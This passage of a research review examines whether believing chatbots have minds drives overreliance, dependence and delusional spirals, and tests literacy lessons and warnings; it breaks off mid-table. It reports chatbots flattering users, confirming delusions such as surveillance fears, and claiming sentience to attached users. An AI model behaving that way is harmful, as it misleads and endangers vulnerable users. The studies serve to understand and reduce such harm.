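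Neither study included bad advice, so it remains possible that people who think a chatbot has feelings like its support more but are just as quick as others to notice when it is wrong.

### Three weeks with a companion

The best trial of long-term use that also measured beliefs found no overall harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

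Guingrich and Graziano also tested whether anthropomorphism mediated the relationship between desire for connection and social impact. They proposed that people who want company see the chatbot as more like a person, which makes the conversations affect their social lives more. The data fit this account. The coefficient was 0.54 between desire for connection on the first day and later anthropomorphism, and 0.30 between anthropomorphism and reported social impact. Their product is an indirect effect of 0.16, a little over half of the total relationship of 0.29 between desire for connection and social impact.

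However, "impact" in this analysis meant any distance from neutral, whether helpful or harmful. When Guingrich and Graziano took direction into account, people who anthropomorphized Replika more said it had helped their relationships more, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71, but they scored no better or worse on a separate 18-question scale of social health. The trial therefore gives no sign that anthropomorphizing the chatbot led to harm, at least over three weeks.

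The results for the word games are another reason for caution. Participants who anthropomorphized the games more also reported a larger social impact, with a coefficient of 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. A word game is unlikely to affect friendships by seeming to have a mind, so part of the link probably reflects enthusiasm for the activity or a habit of giving high ratings. Rating habits can't explain all of it, because the correlation with helpful impact was much weaker for the games and had faded by the second week.

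Participants reported their desire for connection before they knew which activity they would get, so it came before the anthropomorphism. But they rated Replika's humanlike qualities and its impact in the same surveys. Someone who felt that the chatbot was helping might have started to see it as more of a person. The anthropomorphism score also averaged answers about feelings, consciousness, planning and human-likeness, so it cannot separate the belief that Replika has experiences from the belief that it is intelligent.

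The trial did not test whether anyone accepted a false claim. Its closest measure of dependence was a survey four weeks later, in which 14 of 65 people said they had kept using Replika, compared with 40 of 65 who had kept playing the games. That is reassuring about people whom a researcher asks to try a companion chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about people who look for one themselves.

Guingrich and Graziano review two other trials that came closer to measuring dependence. Fang and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants who spent longer with it reported slightly more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the longer conversations. Chandra and colleagues followed 149 people for five weeks. They encouraged some of them to use a chatbot for social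 and emotional conversations, and this group became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. People who saw the AI as more humanlike also reported more attachment, but either could have come first.

### Treating a chatbot as an authority

Trials like these have too few participants to catch rare harms. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers had a Claude model rate the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones.

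The researchers looked for three ways a conversation might disempower someone: by distorting their beliefs about reality, by replacing their value judgments with the chatbot's, or by leading them to act against their own values. They mostly measured the potential for this, since they could seldom tell from a transcript what happened afterward. A conversation had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. They found this severe potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

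They also rated four conditions that they expected to make harm more likely. The rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Condition | Example of a severe case | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A user in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | "I don't know who I am without you" | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | "I can't get through my day without you" | 1 in 2,500 |
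| Authority projection | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases of authority projection (treating the AI's judgment as superior to one's own) were rare. Mild cases, such as telling Claude it is the expert on a subject, occurred in about 1 in 175 conversations.

The more severe any of the four conditions was, the more often a conversation had at least moderate potential for disempowerment. Signs of actual harm were also more common among those conversations, and were most strongly linked to authority projection and attachment. Some users acted on a false belief, for instance by confronting a supposed conspirator. Others sent a message that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Across the whole sample, the researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or misaligned actions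 in 0.018%.

Authority projection and potential harm are linked partly because their definitions overlap. "You know better than me" is an example of moderate authority projection, and "I only trust your ethical guidance" is an example of severe potential for distorted value judgments. One remark could easily raise both ratings, and the same model gave both. The link to actual harm is more informative, because that rating required a sign that the user had adopted a false belief, acted on it or felt regret. The authority rating was also imprecise. The researchers grouped 539 of the flagged conversations by the role that users gave Claude. In the second most common type, users made Claude call them "Master", which is the reverse of authority projection.

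Authority projection is closer to attributed intelligence than to attributed experience, since in its most common type users treated Claude as an expert or a mentor. Attachment need not imply a belief that Claude has feelings. Claude's most common role among attached users was substitute therapist, and a person can value a therapist's help without thinking much about the therapist's feelings. Sharma and colleagues did not rate whether users thought Claude was conscious.

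About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with 5% on health and under 1% on software. The comparison exaggerates the difference in overall risk because the three categories of disempowerment largely concern personal beliefs and values, so a programmer who accepts a serious bug from Claude would not usually count. Still, it suggests that studies that use quizzes and puzzles miss the conversations in which people most often hand over personal decisions.

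The study covers both accepting false claims and emotional dependence, but it cannot show whether belief or harm came first. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a user had treated Claude as an authority for months before anything went wrong. Within single conversations, distorted beliefs usually grew as users looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and users built on the reply. Reliance on Claude for moral verdicts or ready-made messages more often stayed at the same level.

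### Flattery and trust

In most experiments on overreliance, the chatbot introduces the error. In Sharma and colleagues' data, however, the most common way Claude might have distorted a user's view of reality was agreeing with them, and Claude rarely invented claims outright. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives or government agencies were watching them, and Claude treated glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED". A user who accepts such an answer may be trusting their own judgment as much as the chatbot's.

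Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such agreement in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Participants considered interpersonal conflicts, including some from their own lives, and received AI responses that either sided with them or did not. Flattering responses left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses as better and trusted them more. The researchers assigned who received flattering responses, so the flattery came before the trust and helped cause it. They measured judgments that could well be mistaken and willingness to use the AI again, which is much milder than emotional dependence.

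Flattery could therefore lead people to believe that a chatbot understands them, whereas the usual worry is that this belief comes first and leads to trust. For example, someone who is told they were right to be angry may conclude that the chatbot understands them well. The belief would then result from the bad advice, and changing it would not remove the flattery.

Ratings from real users fit the experiment's results. Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average for conversations with signs that users had acted against their values, probably because many of those signs were expressions of regret. Most users never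 press either button, so these ratings may not be typical, but they suggest that people often disapprove when they regret sending a message and seldom notice when their beliefs have been distorted.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which a chatbot's flattery can make a user confident in a false idea, even if the user updates their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. Making the chatbot state only facts reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

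A chatbot may mislead someone even if everything it says is true. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that his neighbor is spying on him. The chatbot mentions five true facts, each twice as likely if the neighbor is spying as if he isn't. If the man assumes that it chose the facts impartially, he should double the odds five times, to 32 to 9, or about 78%. But the chatbot picked those facts because they matched his suspicion and left out the ones that pointed the other way. He could make the same mistake of assuming an impartial selection with a search engine, without believing that it understands anything.

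### Delusional spirals

A delusional spiral is a long series of exchanges in which a user becomes highly confident of an outlandish belief. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages provided by 19 people who reported psychological harm, or by their families. The researchers described 28 kinds of message and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, label the logs. The table gives each kind's average share across users and the number of logs in which it appeared at least five times.

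| Kind of message | Share of that speaker's messages | Logs (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 18 |
| User implied that the chatbot was sentient | 20.6% | 19 |
| User treated the chatbot as a person or as having rights | 18.7% | 19 |
| User endorsed a delusion | 15.5% | 18 |
| User expressed romantic interest in the chatbot | 5.8% | 15 |

The figure for users who implied sentience is probably too high. When people checked a sample of the labels, they agreed with Gemini on only 7 of the 12 messages it had put in this category. If that rate held for all the logs, the true share would be nearer 12%. They agreed with 13 of the 14 labels for the chatbot's own claims.

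Users' belief that the chatbot was sentient seems to have grown along with their attachment to it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. It was 2.3 times as likely to do so after a user treated it as a person. The chatbot may have been responding to the user's belief and also giving the user more reason to hold it. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message, though people in an intense conversation may be both more likely to send such a message and less inclined to stop.

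In some logs, users clearly began with ordinary use. One user asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another used the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

Moore and colleagues think, from reading the transcripts, that beliefs about sentience often came before other delusions. One user believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide against it, and wrote of killing the company's employees. The belief in sentience was part of the reason for these threats. The user later died by suicide. But AI sentience was a main theme in only nine of the 19 logs. Another user, misled by the chatbot's faulty explanation of physics, thought they had invented a way to see the future and decided to notify space agencies. This resembles ordinary overreliance on a wrong answer,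 although the result was far more serious.

The logs that Moore and colleagues studied contain both false claims and emotional attachment, but no comparison group. The researchers also left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Every user implied at some point that the chatbot was sentient, but most people in the ten-country study also rated a chatbot as conscious, and presumably very few of them were in a delusional spiral. Testing whether the belief predicts harm would require logs from equally heavy users who were not harmed.

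### Who drives the spiral?

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used largely the same logs to study the order of events. They modeled the log-odds that a message would endorse a delusion. Each earlier delusional message raised the log-odds by an amount that decayed exponentially at rate λ, halving every ln 2/λ turns.

| Influence | Strength at first (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average over the logs (log-odds) |
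|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest on average, roughly tripling the odds that it would endorse a delusion again. It tended to stay consistent with what it had written, which kept the delusion in front of the user.

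A version of the model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user fit the data significantly worse. This supports the view that the chatbot and the user reinforced each other, but timing alone cannot prove it. A user whose illness was worsening for other reasons might also write more delusional messages after the chatbot wrote some. The model also grouped all delusions together, so it does not show whether belief in the chatbot's sentience came before the other delusions.

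Most of the messages the researchers could trace to a particular model came from GPT-4o, but other models have the problem too. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current chatbots would continue 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had been through such spirals. The chatbots still showed many of the behaviors found in the original logs.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed a larger set of cases, with less detail about each. They used 185 reports to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. Affected people wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners or others wrote the rest. Clinically experienced raters found delusions in 102 reports. The most common theme, found in 47 of these, was that AI is conscious. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

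AI consciousness may have come up so often partly because the form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had said the AI was conscious, alive or real. Raters also counted this belief as a theme of the delusion, so in many cases it was part of the harm and not a separate cause. Some of Moore and colleagues' logs came from the same support group, so the two studies are not fully independent. Morrin and colleagues recorded delusions, isolation and compulsive use, which covers both false beliefs and dependence, but they did not establish when anyone began to think the chatbot was conscious.

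### Who ends up in these studies

People who are lonely or unwell may be more likely to believe a chatbot has a mind and more likely to come to harm. The belief and the harm would then be correlated even if neither caused the other. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users are unwell. Of these, 60% think the chatbot has feelings, and 10% come to harm whether or not they think so. Of the other 9,000, 20% think it has feelings and 1% come to harm.

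| Users | Number | Harmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the chatbot has feelings | 2,400 | 78 | 3.3% |
| Do not think so | 7,600 | 112 | 1.5% |

Believers come to harm more than twice as often, although in this invented example the belief does nothing.

Mental illness was common among the people who reported harm. In Morrin and colleagues' data, 55% of those who wrote about themselves mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, and 8% mentioned a psychotic disorder. Relatives and others who wrote about someone else mentioned a diagnosis in only 9% of cases, perhaps because they did not know about it or did not think to include it. Raters suspected a first episode of mental illness in 45% of all reports, so existing illness may not account for every case. Chatbots may also harm mainly people who are already vulnerable, in which case vulnerability would explain who is harmed, but the chatbot would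 still have contributed to the harm.

Evidence on whether vulnerable people see more of a mind in chatbots is mixed. Lonelier people in Jacobs's thesis attributed more experience to language models, but in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, anthropomorphism correlated with wanting company (0.40) and had almost no correlation with loneliness (0.03). The trial also compared 31 participants who scored higher on loneliness, mental health problems and similar measures with 47 who scored lower, and found no significant difference in social impact. Random assignment prevented vulnerable people from choosing the chatbot more often than others. But the groups were small, and participants used the chatbot for 10 minutes a day, far less than the users whose logs ran to tens of thousands of messages.

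An experiment that tried to cause severe delusions would be unethical, as Mehta and colleagues point out. Instead, before new users of companion apps have their first conversation, researchers could ask them what they think the chatbot can know and feel, record their loneliness and mental health, and then follow them for a year. This would take many thousands of people because severe harm is rare. If those who came to harm had credited the chatbot with more feelings at the start than equally lonely and unwell users did, the belief would have come first. If they credited it with more feelings only once they were talking to it for hours a day, the belief would look more like a product of the relationship than its cause.

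## Does telling people what a chatbot is change what they believe and do?

Explaining chatbots to people before they use them is an easy way to try to prevent overreliance. Researchers can also use it to test whether beliefs cause overreliance, because they can keep the chatbot's answers the same for everyone.

Some explanations describe what kind of thing a chatbot is, while others warn about its mistakes or teach people how to question it. No experiment has clearly changed both what people think of chatbots and how they use them. Some have changed people's beliefs about chatbots without changing how much people rely on them, and others have changed how people use chatbots without changing their opinions of them.

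### Three videos about the same technology

Chen and colleagues made three videos about large language models, each under five minutes long. The videos had the same narrator, similar graphics and the same basic account of how models learn from huge amounts of text. They differed mainly in one section, which presented the models as machines in one video, tools in another and companions in the third. The three framings came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its physical workings, by its purpose, and by its beliefs and intentions.

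The machine video explained that a model repeatedly predicts the next word. Given a sentence that starts "My favorite summer activity is going to the", it might give "beach" and "mountains" high probabilities and pick one. The tool video listed uses for models and gave tips, such as making a request more specific. The companion video compared using a model to "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you" and ended by calling models "social and intelligent beings".

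In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or no video. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

| Type of capacity | Average after the companion video | Average in the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
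| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised attributed intelligence and experience by about half a point each. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. Some may still have given high ratings because they guessed the researchers expected high ratings.

The machine and tool videos did not lower ratings of emotional or cognitive capacities. Emotional ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale, but cognitive ratings could have fallen a long way. Learning that a model chooses words by probability did not make people think it knew or reasoned less. In Stone's experiment, a news story that used computational metaphors had no effect on attributed capacities either. People may see no conflict between predicting words and knowing things.

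People who watched the tool video trusted the models' output more than those who watched the companion video (4.8 against 4.3 out of 7), and the other two groups fell in between. So the companion video led people to see more of a mind in the models, but not to trust them more. This is experimental evidence against the first step in the usual worry, that believing a chatbot has a mind makes people trust it.

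People who watched the machine video, which gave the mechanical explanation, felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (5.0 against 4.5). They were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.2 against 4.7). A teacher who explains word prediction to make students wary could instead make them more comfortable.

### From beliefs to answers

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to some of their 604 new participants, who also answered eight factual questions with help from the fictitious model Theta. The companion video again raised participants' ratings of intelligence and of capacities such as intentions and self-awareness. But the groups hardly differed in how often they agreed with Theta.

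| Video | Agreement with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

These differences are well within what chance could produce. The experiment makes a large effect on reliance unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small one. Going by the correlation in the same data, a person who rated the models' cognitive capacities half a point higher would agree with Theta about 1.5 percentage points more often. The companion group exceeded the average of the other three by roughly that much, but the match may be a coincidence, since each group's figure has a margin of error of about five points. The result is compatible with the belief having either no effect or the small effect the correlation suggests. Telling these apart would take several thousand people.

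The machine video did affect how people reacted when Theta contradicted itself. In one response, Theta told participants that they could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then that the government had completely banned diving there, and then that tour companies offered dives. Overall, participants agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the contradictory ones. Among people who had watched the machine video, agreement fell further, from 87% to 57%. The published averages imply a fall from about 84% to 64% in the other groups.

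People who had watched the machine video reacted more strongly to contradictions, but this does not mean they judged Theta's answers better. Each person saw four contradictory responses, two of them with the right answer, and this group accepted about 0.3 fewer of the four than other people did. Chen and colleagues put contradictions into right and wrong answers equally often, so a contradiction gave no clue to whether Theta was right, and there is no particular reason to think the responses this group rejected were wrong. Across all groups, people chose the correct answer about 45% of the time whether or not Theta had contradicted itself.

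Outside the experiment, a contradiction is a better warning sign, because at least one of the conflicting statements must be false and someone who notices has a reason to check another source. The machine video may be more useful in ordinary life than in a test where people couldn't do that. But it would help only with errors that show up as contradictions. People who had watched it agreed with consistent responses at least as often as everyone else did, and half of those responses were wrong.

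It is unclear why the machine video had this effect, since its script never mentioned that models make mistakes. The script did explain that a model builds a reply one word at a time and can give different answers to the same question. Viewers who picture this process may find it easier to believe that a reply could contradict itself. The video did not lower viewers' ratings of the models' minds, so a lower opinion of those minds probably does not explain the viewers' caution.

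### Motives, metaphors and values

Earlier researchers tried simpler messages. In 2023, Pataranutaporn and colleagues reported that suggesting to people what an AI's motives were before they used it could make it seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) examined how describing technical systems in humanlike terms influences trust. These studies helped establish that the way a system is described deserves attention as well as its design, but an increase in trust is not evidence that people accept more wrong answers.

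A later experiment recorded what people did after a description that made an AI sound more like a person. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people from the United States and India to write two short texts each, on subjects such as a favorite food or asking a boss for time off. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept by pressing a key.

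Some participants first saw bar charts of the AI's "values", such as how important family, work and religion were in its life. The researchers made the charts by putting 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to GPT-4o. The AI's suggestions made up 24% of the finished text among people who saw the charts just before writing, compared with 36% among people who saw no charts. The share was lower with the charts in both countries, at 36% compared with 51% among Indians and 11% compared with 22% among Americans.

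The charts reduced reliance even though they made the AI sound more like a person, so sounding like a person does not always increase reliance. The charts may have worked by showing people where the AI's values differed from their own. Someone who learns that an AI cares little about religion has a reason to describe a religious festival in their own words. In an exploratory analysis of the people who saw charts, those whose social values differed more from the AI's used less of its text. But Gao and colleagues did not measure whether the charts made people see more of a mind in the AI.

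The evidence that the charts reduced reliance is also weaker than the title suggests. Gao and colleagues tested two other versions, in which participants answered the 15 questions about their own values before seeing the charts. In one version, the charts also compared their answers with the AI's. Neither version significantly reduced the AI's share of the text.

Those versions matter because the comparison group, which saw no charts, also answered the 15 questions before writing, while the successful group answered them only afterwards. The two groups therefore differed in when they answered the questions as well as in whether they saw charts, and thinking about one's own values might itself influence how one writes. The version that differed from the comparison group only by adding the charts had no significant effect. The statistical test also treated each person's two texts as if different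 people had written them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The experiment is not direct evidence about overreliance either, because a suggestion about a favorite food is not right or wrong. A person who ignores the suggestion may write a more individual text, which was the researchers' goal, but has not avoided an error.

### A short lesson on ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether a lesson about how ChatGPT works and fails helps people reject its mistakes. The participants were 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. All of them read an introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. Nineteen also read that it is a statistical model that predicts the next piece of text, saw screenshots of its errors, and got advice on writing prompts and using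 it wisely. These nineteen spent about four minutes reading, compared with one minute for the others.

The students then tried to solve eight math puzzles. Under each puzzle was a screenshot of GPT-4o's solution, which was wrong for four of them. Students decided whether to use its answer, and those who declined chose from four other answers. The last two rows of the table show sensitivity (d′) and willingness to accept (c), two measures from signal detection theory, calculated from the group averages.

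| | Full lesson | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63% | 81% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.15 | −0.51 |

The lesson did not significantly reduce overreliance, but it nearly doubled underreliance, with the share of right answers that students rejected rising from 19% to 37%. On average, students who read the full lesson accepted about 0.3 fewer of the four wrong answers and rejected about 0.7 more of the four right ones. The lesson seems to have made students less willing to accept ChatGPT's answers, whether right or wrong. It did not make them better at spotting errors, and on average they judged slightly fewer answers correctly.

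Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because that should have reduced overreliance too. But overreliance did fall by seven points, and with so few students the true change could be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. That range includes a fall as large as the 18-point rise in underreliance, so a general aversion is still a good explanation.

Suspicion of this kind does more harm when a chatbot is usually right. If the same students consulted a chatbot that got 90 of 100 answers right, and the lesson had the same effect, they would avoid fewer than one wrong answer and reject about 16 more right ones. Rejecting a right answer guaranteed a mistake in the experiment, because the researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining choices, but in daily life it may only mean taking a few minutes to find the answer again.

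Students who had read the full lesson felt they had learned more than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. They did not feel significantly better informed about its limitations, even though the lesson had shown them examples. Puppart and Aru suggest that students may already have known about the limitations. If so, they accepted about half of the mistakes they were shown despite knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

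The lesson also did not make students take longer to decide. Students who spent more time on ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but those who spent more time on its right answers also rejected more of them (0.35). Telling students to slow down might therefore lead them to reject more right answers, as the lesson did.

Some earlier texts worked better, and Puppart and Aru cite two. In Chiang and Yin (2021), a short warning that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data reduced overreliance. In Morrill and Noetel (2023), a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Chiang and Yin's warning also told people when to be suspicious. A list of ChatGPT's failings doesn't do this, since seeing a screenshot of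 an invented reference doesn't help a student tell which of eight puzzle solutions is wrong.

### Pupils who knew better and went ahead anyway

People may also fail to act on what they already know. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) watched 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to investigate six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that was either specific or too vague to get a useful explanation. Pupils rated the prompt, either used it or wrote their own, and rated every reply.

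The 63 pupils could barely tell good prompts from bad ones. When they judged a prompt to be bad, they still used it 76% of the time. Only 14 pupils asked follow-up questions, for a total of 22. On average, pupils produced a good explanation for about half of the problems.

The pupils also rated 71% of the replies that experts considered poor as useful, compared with 76% of the good ones. This small difference suggests that the quality of a reply had little influence on pupils' ratings. The 71% alone is weaker evidence of a problem, because Abdelghani and colleagues counted a reply as useful if a pupil gave it 2 or 3 out of 3, and a 2 meant that the information was general or incomplete. The poor replies were mostly vague or superficial, not necessarily false, and a pupil who gave a vague reply a 2 had rated it correctly.

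Pupils with more positive attitudes toward AI were worse at recognizing good prompts (a correlation of −0.49). Those who felt more confident about a subject beforehand were worse at judging replies about it. Neither result shows that teaching pupils to think less of AI would improve their judgment. A later project involving some of the same researchers improved pupils' behavior with little change in their attitudes.

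### Two hours of practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. It covered how language models produce text, why they make mistakes, and why a fluent answer may still be wrong. Pupils then practiced in small groups on tasks unrelated to the later test. They predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation if it fell short.

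Two days later, 116 pupils, 76 who had attended and 40 who had not, worked on six science problems like those in the earlier study. Most used GPT-4o mini.

| Outcome | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague suggested prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted a specific suggested prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

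The difference in follow-up questions is the most striking, because pupils in the earlier study rarely asked any. Pupils who had attended the workshop also distinguished more clearly between replies to specific and vague prompts when they judged whether an answer was correct. Pupils who had not attended scored about four points lower on problems where they replaced a specific prompt with their own than on problems where they used it, while those who had attended scored no lower when they wrote their own.

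Clerc and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the two groups distinguished specific prompts from vague ones (d′ of 0.53 versus 0.28). They suggest that the workshop mainly strengthened the link between noticing a problem and acting on it. That would address the earlier pupils' weakness of using prompts they had just called bad.

Some of the improvement may have had other causes. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so pupils were not randomly assigned, and one group may have been better at science. Twenty-seven pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The comparison group had no lesson, while the workshop group had just spent two hours learning to question AI and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The gain in scores was small, and Clerc and colleagues do not claim that it would last.

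The workshop hardly changed what pupils said about AI. They answered questions before and after it about their attitude toward AI, their trust in it, its usefulness and similar matters, and no single measure changed significantly after a correction for multiple tests. Pupils' opinions before the test also did not predict how they used the chatbot or how well they scored. The questionnaire had no questions about whether a chatbot thinks or feels, so the workshop could have changed those beliefs unnoticed. But pupils could evidently learn to question AI's answers more without losing much trust in it.

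The study does not show whether the workshop reduced overreliance in the strict sense. Its tasks mostly tested whether pupils recognized incomplete answers, and the study did not cover checking facts against other sources. A pupil who asks a good follow-up question may get a fuller answer that is still wrong.

### When the chatbot repeats the user's mistake

Questioning a chatbot can also fail when users say what they think, because they may get their own mistake back as advice. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tried to train people to avoid this. Their 60 participants, who averaged 50 years old and had little experience with chatbots, ranked items by their usefulness for survival in four imaginary scenarios. For each scenario, they ranked the items alone, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version.

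After two scenarios, all participants watched an AI literacy video, which warned that chatbots tend to agree with users. The control group then learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other group learned more about chatbots' tendency to agree and how to counter it, for example by leaving their assumptions out of a prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

The extra training did not make people's final rankings more accurate or reduce how often GPT-4o recommended items that the user had wrongly put among the six most useful. It did make GPT-4o less likely to put those items in the same positions as the user had, reducing the odds by about 75%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from about 27% to 91%. On a related measure, GPT-4o had agreed more closely with the trained group than with the control group before the training, so some of the later fall in agreement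 might have happened anyway.

This training is meant to improve the advice people receive, whereas a warning about overreliance is meant to change how they respond to it. Better advice would help even a user who accepts everything. People whose errors reappeared in GPT-4o's advice did end up with less accurate rankings. But some items may look useful to both people and language models, in which case both would make the same mistake even if the user didn't share their views with the model.

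Both groups had already heard about flattery in the first, general video, so Koyuturk and colleagues tested only whether more detail and specific techniques helped further. They had no group without a lesson, so they couldn't measure the effect of the general video. The result therefore doesn't show that teaching people about flattery is useless.

### What the messages taught

The table compares what changed after each message. "Not measured" in the middle column means that the researchers did not ask what people thought of the chatbot or its mind after the message.

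| Message | Beliefs or opinions about the chatbot | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Models are companions | More attributed intelligence and experience | No clear change |
| Models are machines that predict words | No change in attributed mind | Less agreement with contradictory answers, but not less overall |
| Models are tools, with tips for use | No change in attributed mind | No clear change |
| The AI has particular values | Not measured | Less AI-written text in one version of three |
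| How ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it (four minutes) | Not measured | More right answers rejected, with no clear change for wrong ones |
| How models work and fail, with practice in questioning them (two hours) | Little change in opinions | More follow-up questions, fewer vague prompts accepted, slightly better scores |
| How to avoid flattering answers | Not measured | Fewer exact copies of the user's errors, with no gain in accuracy |

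The companion video changed beliefs most clearly, making people attribute more of a mind to language models. No message in the table is known to have made people attribute less of one. A campaign to convince the public that chatbots do not understand may therefore fail to weaken the belief, even if it explains word prediction accurately, and weakening the belief may not make people noticeably more careful.

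Explaining how models work and listing their failures had mixed effects on behavior. The machine video made people more alert to a flaw they could see, while the short lesson on ChatGPT seems to have made students suspicious of right answers as well as wrong ones. Knowing only that a chatbot makes mistakes gives people a reason to accept fewer answers, but does not help them decide which to reject. For that, they need a sign that a particular answer may be wrong, or a way to check it.

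Practice in questioning answers had the most useful effects, but we can't yet credit the practice itself. The workshop lasted about 30 times as long as the short lesson, a teacher could respond to pupils' questions, and the pupils practiced something very close to what the researchers later measured. The workshop also explained how models work and fail, and the practice may not have helped without those explanations. Even pupils who have learned to question answers can run out of questions to ask. Puppart and Aru's students had no time limit and could work through each puzzle themselves, yet some who rejected ChatGPT's wrong answer then chose another wrong one.

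## Which disclosures and interface changes reduce overreliance?

To use a lesson about chatbots, people have to remember it when a doubtful answer appears, perhaps weeks later. Designers can instead put a warning, a source or an opposing argument beside the answer. Many experiments on these changes measured reliance on right and wrong answers separately, so they are better evidence about overreliance than most research on humanlike design. But few of the researchers asked participants whether they thought the chatbot had a mind.

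### A warning with every answer

Many chatbots carry a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) notes that Claude's appears below the text box in the interface's smallest font.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a more noticeable warning on 400 people in the United States. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After each first answer, they saw GPT-4o advice that the researchers had randomly chosen to be good or bad, then answered again.

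One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw advice with highlighting on the words for which GPT-4o's confidence was lowest. A fourth got an argument for an answer but had to work out which answer it supported. The table covers LSAT questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer. Sensitivity (d′) is calculated from the published rates.

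| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
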